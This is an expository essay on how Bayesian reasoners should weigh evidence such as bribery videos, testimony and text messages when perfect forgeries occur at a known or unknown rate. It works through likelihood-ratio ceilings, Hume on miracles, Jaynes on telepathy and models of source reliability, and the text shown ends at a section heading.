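# Updating Beliefs When Undetectable Forgeries Exist at an Unknown Rate

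## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Some kinds of evidence can be forged so well that nobody can tell the forgery from the real thing by examining it. How to weigh evidence that might be forged in this way is a question in Bayesian epistemology, the study of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence, and also in statistics, the law of evidence and the philosophy of testimony. For example, an anonymous account might post a video of a city official taking an envelope of cash from a contractor. Someone with the right software could have fabricated the video without leaving a trace, and nobody knows how many of the videos in circulation are fabricated. How confident should a viewer be that the official took a bribe?

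Both sides of the case have real counterparts. The OECD's *Bulgarian Mayor Victim of AI-Generated Deepfake Corruption Video* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mayor of Pazardzhik, in Bulgaria, went to the police and prosecutors over a deepfake (an AI-made recording of something that never happened) in which he appeared to accept a bribe. An anonymous account had spread it on social media. Cyprus Mail's *Experts probe shadowy Videogate release* (2026) describes an eight-minute clip released in Cyprus six months earlier, which purported to show how President Nikos Christodoulides and associates accepted cash from donors in 2023 to get round campaign spending caps. IT experts who vetted the clip ruled out AI manipulation. Always trusting video would have led to a mistake in Bulgaria, and always dismissing it as fake would apparently have led to one in Cyprus.

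### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write H for the hypothesis that the official took a bribe, and E for the item, meaning the piece of evidence as the evaluator receives it: in this case, a clip of the official that shows a bribe. The prior is the probability of H before the evaluator sees the item, and the posterior is the probability of H afterwards. Both are easier to handle as odds, which are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite. A prior of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

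posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The likelihood ratio, in the first square bracket, is the probability of the item if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose nobody forges clips. Every clip then comes from the honest process, the ordinary mix of phones, security cameras and leakers that would supply clips in a world without forgers. A genuine clip can still be misleading, since it may show the official collecting on a private loan. To use invented numbers, say that 5% of officials like this one take bribes, that a clip of a bribe-taker shows the bribe 20% of the time, and that a clip of a clean official seems to show one 0.1% of the time. A clip that seems to show a bribe then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.001 = 200, which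 turns prior odds of 1 to 19 into posterior odds of 200 to 19, or a probability of about 91%.

Nearly all of that force comes from the small denominator of the likelihood ratio. If it rises from 0.1% to 1% and nothing else changes, the likelihood ratio falls to 20 and the posterior to 51%. Forgery weakens evidence by raising this denominator. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), a law-review article on faked recordings in court, follows the philosopher Don Fallis in arguing that deepfakes raise the chance that a video of an event would exist even though the event never took place, so all videos, including truthful ones, carry less information.

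Fallis calls such a video a "false positive", but people who build deepfake detectors use that term for the opposite error, a genuine clip that their software flags as fake. The terms "wrongful acceptance" (accepting a forged or wrong item) and "wrongful rejection" (rejecting a genuine or correct one) are harder to confuse.

### What makes a forgery perfect

Most fakes in the news are not perfect. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes a video, circulated in October 2026, of an officer freeing a trapped bear cub. A verification tool found a digital watermark in the file showing that OpenAI's software had produced it, so inspecting the file was enough to identify the video as fake.

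There are reasons to expect less of this luck in future. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that deepfakes are becoming more realistic and harder to identify, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Diamantis and colleagues add that whoever builds a generator can train it against each new detector, so publishing a flaw in fakes helps builders remove it. Soon after researchers noticed that faked faces blinked wrongly, generators could produce faces that passed the test. Extrapolating from this, Diamantis and colleagues define "deepest fakes" as fakes that cost nothing to make and that "no procedure relying on the content of the media alone" could tell from a real recording.

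The term perfect forgery keeps the middle of that definition and drops both ends. A perfect forgery is a forged item that no inspection of the item itself can tell from a genuine one. It need not be a recording, since a letter, a spoken statement or an AI model's answer would qualify too, and it need not be cheap. (Price matters a great deal to how many forgeries there are. It has no bearing on whether a given one leaves a trace.)

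If the forgeries among clips of the same scene are perfect, any blur, shadow or compression artefact is equally common in the forged and genuine clips. A laboratory finding of "no sign of manipulation" is then equally probable whether a clip is forged or genuine, so it does not change the odds of forgery. In signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell two kinds of thing apart, the laboratory's sensitivity would be zero.

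The subject of a clip can be evidence of whether somebody forged it, even when no detail of the image is. Forgers choose their subjects, and they may well produce bribery scenes far more often than cameras record real bribes.

The definition also allows a forgery to differ from the real thing in anything outside the item itself, including its source, its timing and its fit with other facts. In March 2026 a video circulated in which the Philippine representative Mica Gonzales seemed to admit to receiving a suitcase full of cash. MindaNews' *Viral video of Rep. Gonzales addressing ‘suitcase’ issue is AI-generated* (2026) explains that it was a deepfake built from an older, unrelated video of her. A viewer who finds the older video can expose a fake like that one, even if the image has no visible flaws.

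Context can also be evidence that an item is genuine. Diamantis and colleagues imagine a woman who films her dog doing a trick and accidentally records a car crash in the background. She has no stake in the lawsuit that follows, and the original file is still on her phone. Software could have produced the same footage, but she had no apparent reason to fake it.

The Cyprus clip shows how much the results of a technical inquiry can differ from those of an inquiry into provenance, the record of where a clip came from and who has handled it. Politis' *Is the Video Leaked by “Emily Thompson” on X an AI Product?* finds no obvious technical signs of AI manipulation but does not rule it out. The circumstances of the video's production, the possibility of editing and the identity of its makers remain uncertain. The technical finding is some evidence against a clumsy fake but none against a perfect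 forgery. The case against a perfect forgery must rest entirely on provenance, which the inquiry could not establish.

### Three quantities that share the name "base rate"

Discussions of forgery often appeal to "the base rate", and the phrase can mean at least three different numbers. Counting clips keeps them apart.

This example uses 10,000 clips, each of a different official, and keeps the earlier assumptions: 5% of the officials take bribes, and honest clips show a bribe 20% of the time for guilty officials and 0.1% of the time for clean ones. Forgers supply 200 of the clips. They pick officials without regard to guilt, and half of their clips show a bribe. The clips that show a bribe divide as follows (rounded to whole clips).

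| Clips that show a bribe | Official took one | Official did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the honest process | 98 | 9 | 107 |
| From a forger | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 103 | 104 | 207 |

Before anyone has seen what an item shows, the chance that it comes from a forger is the forgery rate, ε. Here it is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Trust, τ, is the chance that the item comes from the honest process, which is 1 − ε, or 98%.

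The forged share is the proportion of forgeries among the items that point to the hypothesis. It is 100 out of 207, or 48%.

The last term, P(E | not H), is the chance of seeing such an item if the hypothesis is false. Of the 9,500 clips of clean officials, 104 show a bribe, so this chance is 1.1%.

Someone who hears that "only 2% of clips are fake" and concludes that a bribery clip is 98% likely to be genuine has confused the forgery rate with the forged share, and underestimates the chance of forgery by a factor of more than twenty. The two are easy to confuse because both could be described as how often clips are fake. They differ because genuine clips rarely show bribes, whereas half of these forgeries do.

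(The forged share is not the chance that the accusation is false, either. Five of the forged clips show officials who really did take bribes, and nine of the honest ones mislead.)

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the general relation between the first two numbers. Their evaluator receives an item that supposedly comes from a stated process, trusts that account with probability τ, and otherwise thinks some alternative process produced the item. Bayes' rule then revises the trust itself:

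trust after seeing E = τ × P(E | honest) / [τ × P(E | honest) + ε × P(E | forger)]

In the example, P(E | honest) is 107 in 9,800, about 1.1%, and P(E | forger) is 50%. Trust drops from 98% to 52%, which is one minus the forged share. In general, trust rises only when the honest process was more likely than the alternative to produce the item.

Noor and Yang illustrate this with a text message from a sibling's number that asks for money. If the sibling texts all the time, the message is probably what it seems. If the sibling nearly always phones, the same message becomes far rarer as a genuine request, 0.0003 times as likely in their figures, whether or not the sibling needs help. A scammer would send it regardless. The trust beforehand can be identical in the two families and the trust afterwards very different. (They concede that an unusual text might instead suggest an emergency. Doubt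 about the source makes rarity matter, and the direction depends on the details.)

A formula for an item's strength as evidence takes ε as an input, and P(E | not H) is the denominator of the item's likelihood ratio. Uncertainty about how common forgery is means uncertainty about ε, which is also what a random sample of all items would be used to estimate. Whether to treat the clip as genuine depends on the forged share, because the evaluator decides after seeing what the clip shows. A decision about the official depends on the posterior for H, which in the table is 103 out of 207, or about 50%, compared with 91% without forgers.

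### Two kinds of ignorance

An evaluator who knew every number in that table would still not know whether the clip on screen was one of the 107 or one of the 100. This is ignorance about the item. The evaluator can still calculate a probability, as they could for the next card from a deck whose composition is known.

Most evaluators are worse off because they do not know ε, the share of clips that forgers supply. With everything else in the example fixed, about 4% of the bribery clips are forgeries if forgers supply one clip in a thousand, and about 92% are if they supply one in five. An evaluator who knows only that ε lies between one in a thousand and one in five has learned very little about whether the clip is genuine.

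The two kinds of ignorance require different evidence. A phone call to the restaurant where the envelope supposedly changed hands may settle whether this clip is a forgery, but it will provide little evidence about clips in general. Learning the forgery rate, ε, requires an audit that checks a random sample of many clips against a source of truth that does not depend on how they look. Even a perfect audit that determined ε exactly could leave the evaluator uncertain whether this clip is forged.

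Counting the forgeries people catch is no substitute for knowing how often people forge. When Diamantis and colleagues searched American federal and state cases in September 2024, they found only twenty that mentioned deepfakes, and they knew of no reported case in which a court had found that evidence in the record was a deepfake. They took this as a sign that courts rarely catch deepfakes, since most judges would not think to suspect one. That seems right, but the record would look the same if hardly anyone had tried to use deepfakes as evidence. Inspection never detects a perfect forgery, so the number of perfect forgeries caught depends on how often context exposes them at least as much as on how often people make them.

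How much evidence does one item give an evaluator who knows ε, and how does that change when ε is uncertain? Can any amount of data determine ε, and if not, should the evaluator reason with a single probability, a range or the worst case? What conclusions can testimony and recordings still support, and when is it better to accept an item, reject it or spend resources checking it? Raters, the people who judge the outputs of AI models, often to supply training data, face a version of the same problem, because an output can be persuasive and wrong.

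## What one item is worth when the forgery rate is known

An evaluator who knows the forgery rate can calculate exactly how much one item is worth. (An evaluator who is unsure of ε also needs a prior over its possible values.)

An item E can arrive by two routes. With chance 1 − ε it comes from the honest process, which produces E with probability a if the hypothesis H is true and b if H is false. With chance ε it comes from a forger, who produces E with probability f₁ if H is true and f₀ if H is false. Adding the two routes gives

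P(E | H) = (1 − ε)a + εf₁

P(E | not H) = (1 − ε)b + εf₀

and the likelihood ratio is the first line divided by the second. (This assumes that a forger is equally likely to be at work whether or not H is true. If that is wrong, each line needs its own ε.)

### The ceiling of 1/ε

The simplest forger to analyse always produces the incriminating item, whether or not the official is guilty. Then f₁ and f₀ are both 1, and

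likelihood ratio = [(1 − ε)a + ε] / [(1 − ε)b + ε]

The top of this fraction is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The bottom cannot fall below ε, because the forger contributes ε even if the honest process never errs. So the ratio cannot exceed 1/ε. If such forgers supply 5% of items, no item can multiply the odds by more than 20.

If an honest process shows the item with chance 0.9 when H is true and 0.001 when H is false, the likelihood ratio without forgers is 900. At a forgery rate of ε = 5%, the ratio falls to 0.905 / 0.05095, or about 17.8. Better equipment would hardly help, since an honest camera that never falsely showed a bribe (b = 0) would raise the ratio only to 18.1.

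If the item were a hundred times rarer under both hypotheses, perhaps because cameras are seldom in the room when officials meet contractors, the honest chances would be 0.009 and 0.00001. Their ratio would still be 900, but with the same 5% of forgers the item's likelihood ratio would be 0.05855 / 0.0500095, or about 1.17. An evaluator who starts at even odds would go to 95% on seeing the common item but only 54% on seeing the rare one.

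Genuine footage became a hundred times scarcer while the forgers kept working at the same pace, so with even prior odds the forged share rises from about 10% to about 92%. The same arithmetic gives a tighter ceiling than 1/ε. When b is zero, the ceiling is 1 + a(1 − ε)/ε, which is 1 + 19a at a forgery rate of 5%. An item can therefore be worth much only if the honest process would probably have produced it if the hypothesis were true.

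| Forgery rate ε | Ceiling 1/ε | Ratio for the common item | Ratio for the rare item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 900 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 450 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 82 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 20 | 17.8 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 5 | 4.6 | 1.04 |

One forgery in a thousand halves the value of the common item. When H is false, the honest process misleads only once in a thousand times, so adding forgeries at that rate doubles the chance of a misleading item. The same forgery rate does proportionally more damage to a more accurate process.

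Forgers who produce the item only some of the time do less harm, and the ceiling rises to 1/(εf₀). In the earlier bribery example, forgers supplied 2% of clips and half of those forgeries showed a bribe, so the ceiling was 100. The actual likelihood ratio was about 19, down from 200.

The product εf₀ also helps with the question of which fakes ε should count. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, a paper on the epistemology of online misinformation, argues that only relevant and convincing fakes weaken an item as evidence. Most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and it seems odd that they would cast doubt on a video of a politician's speech. But Harris finds it difficult to say which fakes are relevant. For a video of a politician using a slur, they could be fakes of that politician, of politicians in general, or of anyone using slurs.

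The likelihood ratio does not depend on whether the evaluator counts makers of pornography among the forgers. Including them raises ε and lowers f₀, since they never produce the video in question, and the ratio stays the same. The evaluator does need to know how often forgers produce this kind of scene, which cannot be learned from an overall count of deepfakes.

Whether a fake is convincing depends on who evaluates it. If an evaluator can tell a fake from the real item, that fake drops out of their calculation. Perfect forgeries lower the item's value as evidence for every evaluator.

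### Why a surprising item lowers trust

The rare item's sharp loss of value seems to violate the textbook rule that only the likelihood ratio counts. D'Agostini (2010) points out in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, that an item with a likelihood ratio of 1 changes nothing, however small the two probabilities are. By the same rule, an item with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 should be worth exactly as much as one with probabilities of 0.009 and 0.00001.

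Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity: if one scales an item's probability by the same factor under every hypothesis, the posterior does not change. They argue that it is a mark of complete trust in the stated source. Write σ for the stated process and ρ for the alternative the evaluator has in mind. Someone with trust τ should apply Bayes' rule to the mixture

τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

This is the same calculation as above in different notation. The probabilities a and b are those under σ, f₁ and f₀ are those under ρ, and τ is 1 − ε. Making the item rarer under σ does not change its probability under ρ, so ρ contributes a larger share of the item's total probability. Bayes' rule still applies, using the ratio for the whole mixture. If τ is 1, the second term vanishes and homogeneity holds again.

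Conversely, the paper's main theorem derives the formula from behaviour. Noor and Yang start with conditions on how a person chooses between bets after receiving an item. One condition is that a person who would prefer bet f to bet g whichever of two processes had produced the item should also prefer f without knowing which process it was. (A bookmaker could extract money from anyone who violated this, by trading with them before and after revealing the process.) Another is that beliefs should move back towards the prior if the item becomes more probable by the same amount under every hypothesis. Together with homogeneity and two more technical conditions, these imply that the person updates as a fully trusting Bayesian. Without homogeneity, the other conditions imply that the person updates on some mixture of the form τσ + (1 − τ)ρ.

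So anyone who accepts the other conditions but doubts a source has to express that doubt as a mixture. This is a strong reason to use the formula, but it doesn't help in choosing τ, since a person can satisfy every condition and still be wildly wrong about how common forgery is. The theorem also holds τ and ρ fixed across everything the source might claim, which poorly describes forgers who choose their methods strategically.

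The posterior is also a weighted average of what the evaluator would believe if the item were certainly honest and what they would believe if it were certainly forged. The weights are the trust and the forged share after seeing the item. For the rare item above, the average is 8% of 99.9% plus 92% of 50%, which gives the 54% found earlier. Because the item was so surprising, nearly all the weight has moved to the possibility that it is forged and gives no evidence about H.

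The text message from a sibling asking for money shows how this can reverse a decision. Noor and Yang give lending a payoff of +1 if the sibling needs the money and −1 if not, and refusing a payoff of 0, so lending is right if the chance of need is above one half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 20% before the message arrives, and that 1% of the time there is a scammer who would certainly send the request. Otherwise, a sibling who regularly texts would send it with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.01 if not. The likelihood ratio is about 25, which raises the chance of need to 86%, so the recipient should lend.

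An honest message from the sibling who usually phones is 0.0003 times as likely, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. The chance that the sibling is in need stays at 20%, trust in the message falls from 99% to 0.3%, and the recipient should refuse.

People seem to react to rarity in roughly this way. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which subjects updated less, on average, when a signal was rarer under both hypotheses, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio stayed the same. They also cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not fully confident in the process that generated their information. If such people's alternative theory is that the signal is pure noise, Bayes' rule requires them to update less than an experimenter who knows the signals are honest would expect.

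### Miracles, lotteries and telepathy

The idea that an unlikely story gives us reason to doubt its teller is much older than these formulas. David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748) argues that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. When the forgery rate ε is known, the ceiling gives a version of this rule. If false witnesses always report the miracle, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/ε, so the prior odds of the miracle must be at least ε for belief to reach even odds. Someone who puts the odds of a resurrection at one in a billion would need a witness with less than about a one in a billion chance of falsely reporting one.

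One objection is that people often believe reports of improbable events. Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes' work after Bayes died, raised it in 1767 with the example of a lottery. A newspaper is far more likely to make a mistake than any particular ticket is to win, yet readers believe the newspaper when it prints the winning number, and they seem to be right to do so.

In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace compared two reports from a witness who lies one time in ten. In the first case, someone draws a number from an urn holding the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the witness announces 79. In the second, someone draws a ball from an urn holding 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces white. Drawing 79 and drawing the white ball each had a prior probability of one in a thousand, but the first report is 90% likely to be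 true and the second less than 1%.

The two cases differ in f₀. A lying witness to the lottery has 999 false numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, so εf₀ is about one in ten thousand and the report can have a likelihood ratio of nearly 9,000. A witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white", so f₀ is 1 and the likelihood ratio is 9. Rarity is suspicious only if it constrains a liar less than an honest witness. The same applies to homogeneity. If whatever makes an item scarce makes forged versions equally scarce, its likelihood ratio does not change.

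Hume could have replied that people love to tell and hear marvellous stories, as he also believed. If so, miracles resemble the white ball more than the number 79, and f₀ is high. But this is an empirical claim about liars and could be false in a given case. The philosopher John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), complains that Hume's maxim on its own is close to a truism. It requires comparing two probabilities but leaves open whether some testimony, particularly from several independent witnesses, might pass the test. That seems right to the extent that the ceiling of 1/ε applies to one item. Whether further items can raise it depends on how independent their forgers are.

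Hume's readers also judge the witness by the event, and Bayes' rule supports them. At ε = 5%, the likelihood ratio of the common item is 17.8 for every evaluator, but the forged share depends on the evaluator's prior. It is about 10% for someone who started at even odds and about 84% for someone who gave H a 1% chance, because honest footage of something that probably did not happen is scarce. Two people who agree on the forgery rate can therefore see the same clip and disagree sharply about whether it is genuine, without either making a mistake. Noor and Yang derive a kind of confirmation bias from this. People who are confident in a view and suspect that a source is less accurate than it claims will treat contrary reports as evidence for that suspicion.

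The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied the same reasoning to telepathy in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). In the experiments he discussed, Gloria Stewart guessed which of five cards another person was looking at. Luck alone would make about 20% of guesses correct, but she got 9,410 right out of 37,100, or about 25%. The probability of that score by luck is of the order of 10⁻¹³⁹, which seems to oblige even an extreme sceptic to accept telepathy.

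Jaynes did not, because telepathy and luck are not the only hypotheses. The experimenters might have made a mistake, or somebody might have cheated, and such explanations account for the score at least as well as telepathy does. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a reader gives telepathy a prior of one in a trillion and deception a prior of one in a thousand. The score eliminates luck and does nothing to separate the other two. Telepathy rises to about one in a billion, and deception rises from 0.1% to near certainty. Telepathy has gained a factor of a thousand, which is 1/ε, and a reader could not be moved further by a million more guesses reported by the same people. On Jaynes' account, sensational reports can therefore have the opposite of their intended effect. (Samuel Soal, who ran the tests with a colleague, turned out to deserve suspicion. In 1978 Betty Markwick published strong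 evidence that Soal had manipulated the data in another telepathy series.)

D'Agostini reaches the same limit by separating an event from the report of it. One type of box contains only white balls, and another contains one white ball and twelve black ones. Seeing a white ball favours the all-white box by a factor of 13. Hearing from a witness that the ball was white is different evidence, and how much weaker it is depends on a "lie factor", λ. This is the chance that the witness says "white" if the ball was black, divided by the chance that they say it if the ball was white. The report's likelihood ratio is then 13 / (1 + 12λ), which is 13 for a perfectly reliable witness, about 5.9 if λ is 0.1, and 1 if λ is 1.

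If the second box held a single white ball among a million, seeing white would favour the all-white box by a factor of a million, but a report of white from a witness with a lie factor of 0.1 would favour it by a factor of only about 10. In general, a report can favour the all-white box by at most a factor of 1/λ, where λ is the lie factor. If the witness tells the truth except when a forger replaces them and says "white" regardless, λ equals the forgery rate ε. The lie factor can be easier to estimate than a forgery rate because it includes honest mistakes as well as lies and depends only on how the witness behaves.

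### Do deepfakes make videos less informative?

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis uses a measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms to argue that deepfakes make videos less informative. As Atencia-Linares and Artiga explain in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), a signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The higher the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries. The measure also depends on the receiver, because two signals that a receiver cannot tell apart must carry the same information for that receiver.

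Fallis compares videos with the colouring of coral snakes. Bright bands are a less reliable sign of venom where harmless snakes have evolved the same bands, even if the coral snakes have not changed.

The formula supports the claim as long as forgers don't track the truth better than cameras do. As ε grows, the likelihood ratio moves steadily from a/b, the ratio for the honest process, to f₁/f₀, the ratio for forgers. If forgers ignore the truth, f₁/f₀ is 1 and every additional forgery reduces the information. Forgers could track the truth better than cameras, for example if a police officer planted drugs only on people the officer knew were dealing, but this is hardly typical of deepfakes.

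Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate the argument with a video of a politician committing a crime, whose chance of being true falls from 0.9 to 0.5 once deepfakes are around. These numbers are posteriors, so they do not measure information directly. But if the prior has not changed, the odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to even, so the likelihood ratio must have fallen by a factor of nine. A forgery rate of about 0.8% is enough to cause that drop for the item with a ratio of 900.

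Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that the information falls but deny that this is a serious threat. They draw on the study of animal signals, which stay broadly reliable despite mimics. Nestlings and their parents have a common interest in honest begging. Funnel-web spiders signal their weight by vibrating a web, which is difficult for a light spider to fake. A weak peacock cannot sustain a showy tail, and rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call. They argue that photography has similar protections. Most people who share pictures want them to be accurate, cameras work automatically, fakes are harder to make than honest photographs, and professions such as photojournalism punish cheats. They conclude that fakes should remain a small proportion of all images.

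Some of these protections look weak for the items that matter most here. A family filling a photo album wants it to be accurate, as do the people who look at it, but someone who wants an official out of office benefits from a bribery clip whether or not it is true. A forger can be punished only if someone exposes the fake, and only context can expose a perfect forgery. The argument that fakes are hard to make is also weaker now. In 2022 a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and a lot of footage of the target. Whoever made the fake video of the officer and the bear cub could simply use OpenAI's software. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledged that images could lose their value as signals if faking them became as easy as taking them.

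Suppose the protections do work and only 1% of videos are forgeries. Most videos are then accurate, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga predict, and the common item in the table keeps a likelihood ratio of 82, but the rare item's ratio falls to 1.9. An incriminating video can therefore still be weak evidence when the overall forgery rate is low, because it is not a typical video. In Harris's example, a video of a politician uttering a slur seems more open to doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, although software could produce either. Cameras record platitudes every day, and hardly anyone would bother to forge one.

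Atencia-Linares and Artiga also reply that even if deepfakes came to outnumber honest videos, people might still do better to trust video, because most of the fakes might be funny clips of cats, and believing those does little harm. They say explicitly that this uses a broader sense of "reliable", in which a signal is reliable if people do better on average by believing it than by ignoring it. That is reasonable to care about, but it is a point about decisions. The harm done by mistakes does not appear in the likelihood ratio, so a low level of harm cannot restore information that a video has lost. Fake cat videos also do not bear on Fallis's case, since a forger who only makes cat videos has an f₀ of zero for bribery.

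The last argument is that fakes depend on genuine images. A harmless snake gains nothing from its bands once predators stop avoiding banded snakes, and deepfakes would likewise become pointless if nobody believed videos. This limits forgery, but perhaps only very loosely. Atencia-Linares and Artiga themselves note that pollinators may keep visiting flowers even if fakes are much more common than real ones, as long as they lose little by visiting a fake and lose a lot by missing a real flower. Ordinary videos of birthdays and traffic also maintain most of people's trust in video, and forgers of bribery clips can rely on that trust. Bribery clips could therefore become nearly worthless as evidence long before people stopped believing video in general.

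## How uncertainty about the forgery rate changes the calculation

An evaluator who does not know the forgery rate ε can assign a probability to each possible value and average over them. With a single item, the calculation is no harder than with a known rate, but when several items share one unknown rate, the uncertainty can change the answer by a factor of hundreds.

### One item depends only on the mean

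Let m be the mean of the evaluator's distribution over ε: each possible rate multiplied by its probability, all added up. At any particular rate, the item appears with probability (1 − ε)a + εf₁ if the hypothesis H is true. (As before, a is the chance that the honest process produces the item, and f₁ is the chance that a forger does.) This expression is linear in ε, meaning that it contains no squares or higher powers. Averaging a linear expression just replaces ε with its mean, so

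P(E | H) = (1 − m)a + mf₁

P(E | not H) = (1 − m)b + mf₀

The likelihood ratio is therefore the same as if the evaluator knew that the rate was m, however spread out the distribution is. Someone who knows that forgers supply half of all items should draw the same conclusion from one item as someone who considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Noor and Yang can describe doubt about a source with a single number for trust because their evaluator updates on a single signal.

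Suppose ε is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, so m is 25.5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the honest process never errs and that forgers always produce the incriminating item. The item is then certain to appear if H is true and has a 25.5% chance of appearing if H is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.255, or about 3.9.

Averaging the likelihood ratios themselves gives a very different, incorrect answer. The ratio is 100 if the forgery rate is 1% and 2 if it is 50%, so the average is 51. But about 98% of misleading items come from the world with the 50% rate, so an evaluator who sees one is probably in that world. The low ratio should therefore get far more weight than the high one.

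The result depends on ε being independent of H, which could easily be false. An official's enemies might turn to forgery mainly when they have no real footage to leak, which would make forgery more common for clean officials. If a clean official had an 80% chance of facing the 50% forgery rate, the mean rate for clean officials would be 40.2%, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 2.5. The result also assumes that forgers behave the same way whatever the rate. If they incriminate people more often when forgery is more common, the evaluator has to average the product εf₀ rather than ε alone.

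### Ten items share one unknown rate

Suppose ten clips all show the official taking bribes. Given the rate, each clip separately has a chance ε of coming from a forger. If one forger made all ten, they would be much weaker evidence, for a different reason. If H is false, all ten must be forgeries, which has probability ε¹⁰ at any given rate. The evaluator therefore needs the mean of ε¹⁰, which the mean of ε alone does not determine because the probability is no longer linear in ε.

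If ε is 1% or 50% with equal chance, the mean of ε¹⁰ is almost exactly half of 0.5¹⁰, and the ten clips have a likelihood ratio of about 2,050. If the evaluator knew the rate was 25.5%, the average of the two, the ratio would be about 860,000. An evaluator who started at odds of 1 to 10,000 would reach a probability of 17% in the first case and 99% in the second.

Most of the loss comes from what the first clip implies about the others. If the official is clean, that clip is a forgery, and a forgery is 50 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Under that assumption, the chance that ε is 50% rises from one half to 98%. The second clip then multiplies the odds by only 2.04, and each later clip by almost exactly 2. An evaluator who knew the rate was 25.5% would multiply the odds by 3.9 for every clip.

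The table also shows the case of complete ignorance, in which every rate is equally likely. The mean of εⁿ is then 1/(n + 1), so n agreeing items have a likelihood ratio of just n + 1.

| Agreeing items | ε is 1% or 50% | ε known to be 25.5% | Every ε equally likely | ε known to be 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 15.4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 64 | 930 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,050 | 860,000 | 11 | 1,020 |

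As agreeing items accumulate, their combined likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the highest forgery rates that the evaluator takes seriously. If there is even a 1% chance that every item of this kind is forged, the mean of εⁿ can never fall below 1%, so no number of agreeing items can have a likelihood ratio above 100. A single item's likelihood ratio has a ceiling of 1/ε, and a whole collection's has a ceiling of 1 divided by the chance that every item is forged. This second ceiling limited the strength of the telepathy reports as evidence.

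### Revising belief and trust together

In these examples, the evaluator learns something about both H and the forgers from each item. Philosophers have modeled the same double inference for witnesses and measuring instruments. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) studied how far results from an instrument that may not work can confirm a hypothesis, including when a scientist repeats the same measurement. Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) applies the approach to testimony.

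In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the prior for H and r the trust that the source is reliable. Let a be the chance that a randomiser asserts H. (This a is theirs, and is not the a of the honest process above.) When the source asserts H, Bayes' rule gives

P′(H) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

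P′(REL) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

where P′ marks a probability after the report and REL means that the source is reliable. Suppose an account that the evaluator trusts at 80% reports that an official took a bribe, which the evaluator had thought 10% likely, and that a randomiser would say this half the time. Belief in the bribe rises from 10% to 50%, and trust in the account falls from 80% to about 44%. In general the odds that the source is reliable change by a factor of h/a, so trust falls whenever h is below a.

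For one report, this is the earlier mixture of an honest process and a forger. If the account repeats its claim, the two reports must be evaluated together, because the account is either reliable both times or random both times. This gives a belief of 65% and trust of 62%. A natural shortcut is to put the new values of 50% and 44% back into the formulas as fresh priors, but this gives a belief of 72% and leaves trust at 44%.

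The shortcut goes wrong because the first report ties the two questions together. If the account is reliable, the official certainly took the bribe, but the separate figures of 50% and 44% leave out this connection. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call the correct calculation global and the shortcut local. Local updating can give different answers when the same reports arrive in a different order, which is hard to defend as rational. They still study local updating because real people cannot foresee everything a source might later say and would struggle to remember every past report and recalculate from the beginning each time.

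In the global version, if the account's reports are yes, then no, then yes, it cannot be perfectly reliable, so trust in it drops to zero and belief in H returns to its prior. This is odd, because it would happen fairly soon even to a source that is right nine times in ten.

Sharing one source usually makes reports worth less, as sharing one forgery rate did. With the numbers above, two reports from the same account have a likelihood ratio of 17, and one report each from two unrelated accounts would have a ratio of 81. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, examined the general idea that results from several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more than results from one. It has exceptions. If trust starts at 20% and a randomiser would make the claim only 20% of the time, two reports from one source have a ratio of 7.3,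 and two from separate sources have a ratio of 5.1. A randomiser would rarely make the same unlikely claim twice, so the repetition is itself evidence that the source is reliable. (A forger who always incriminates the official offers no such reassurance, because repetition is exactly what one would expect from them.)

### A model that allows for systematic liars

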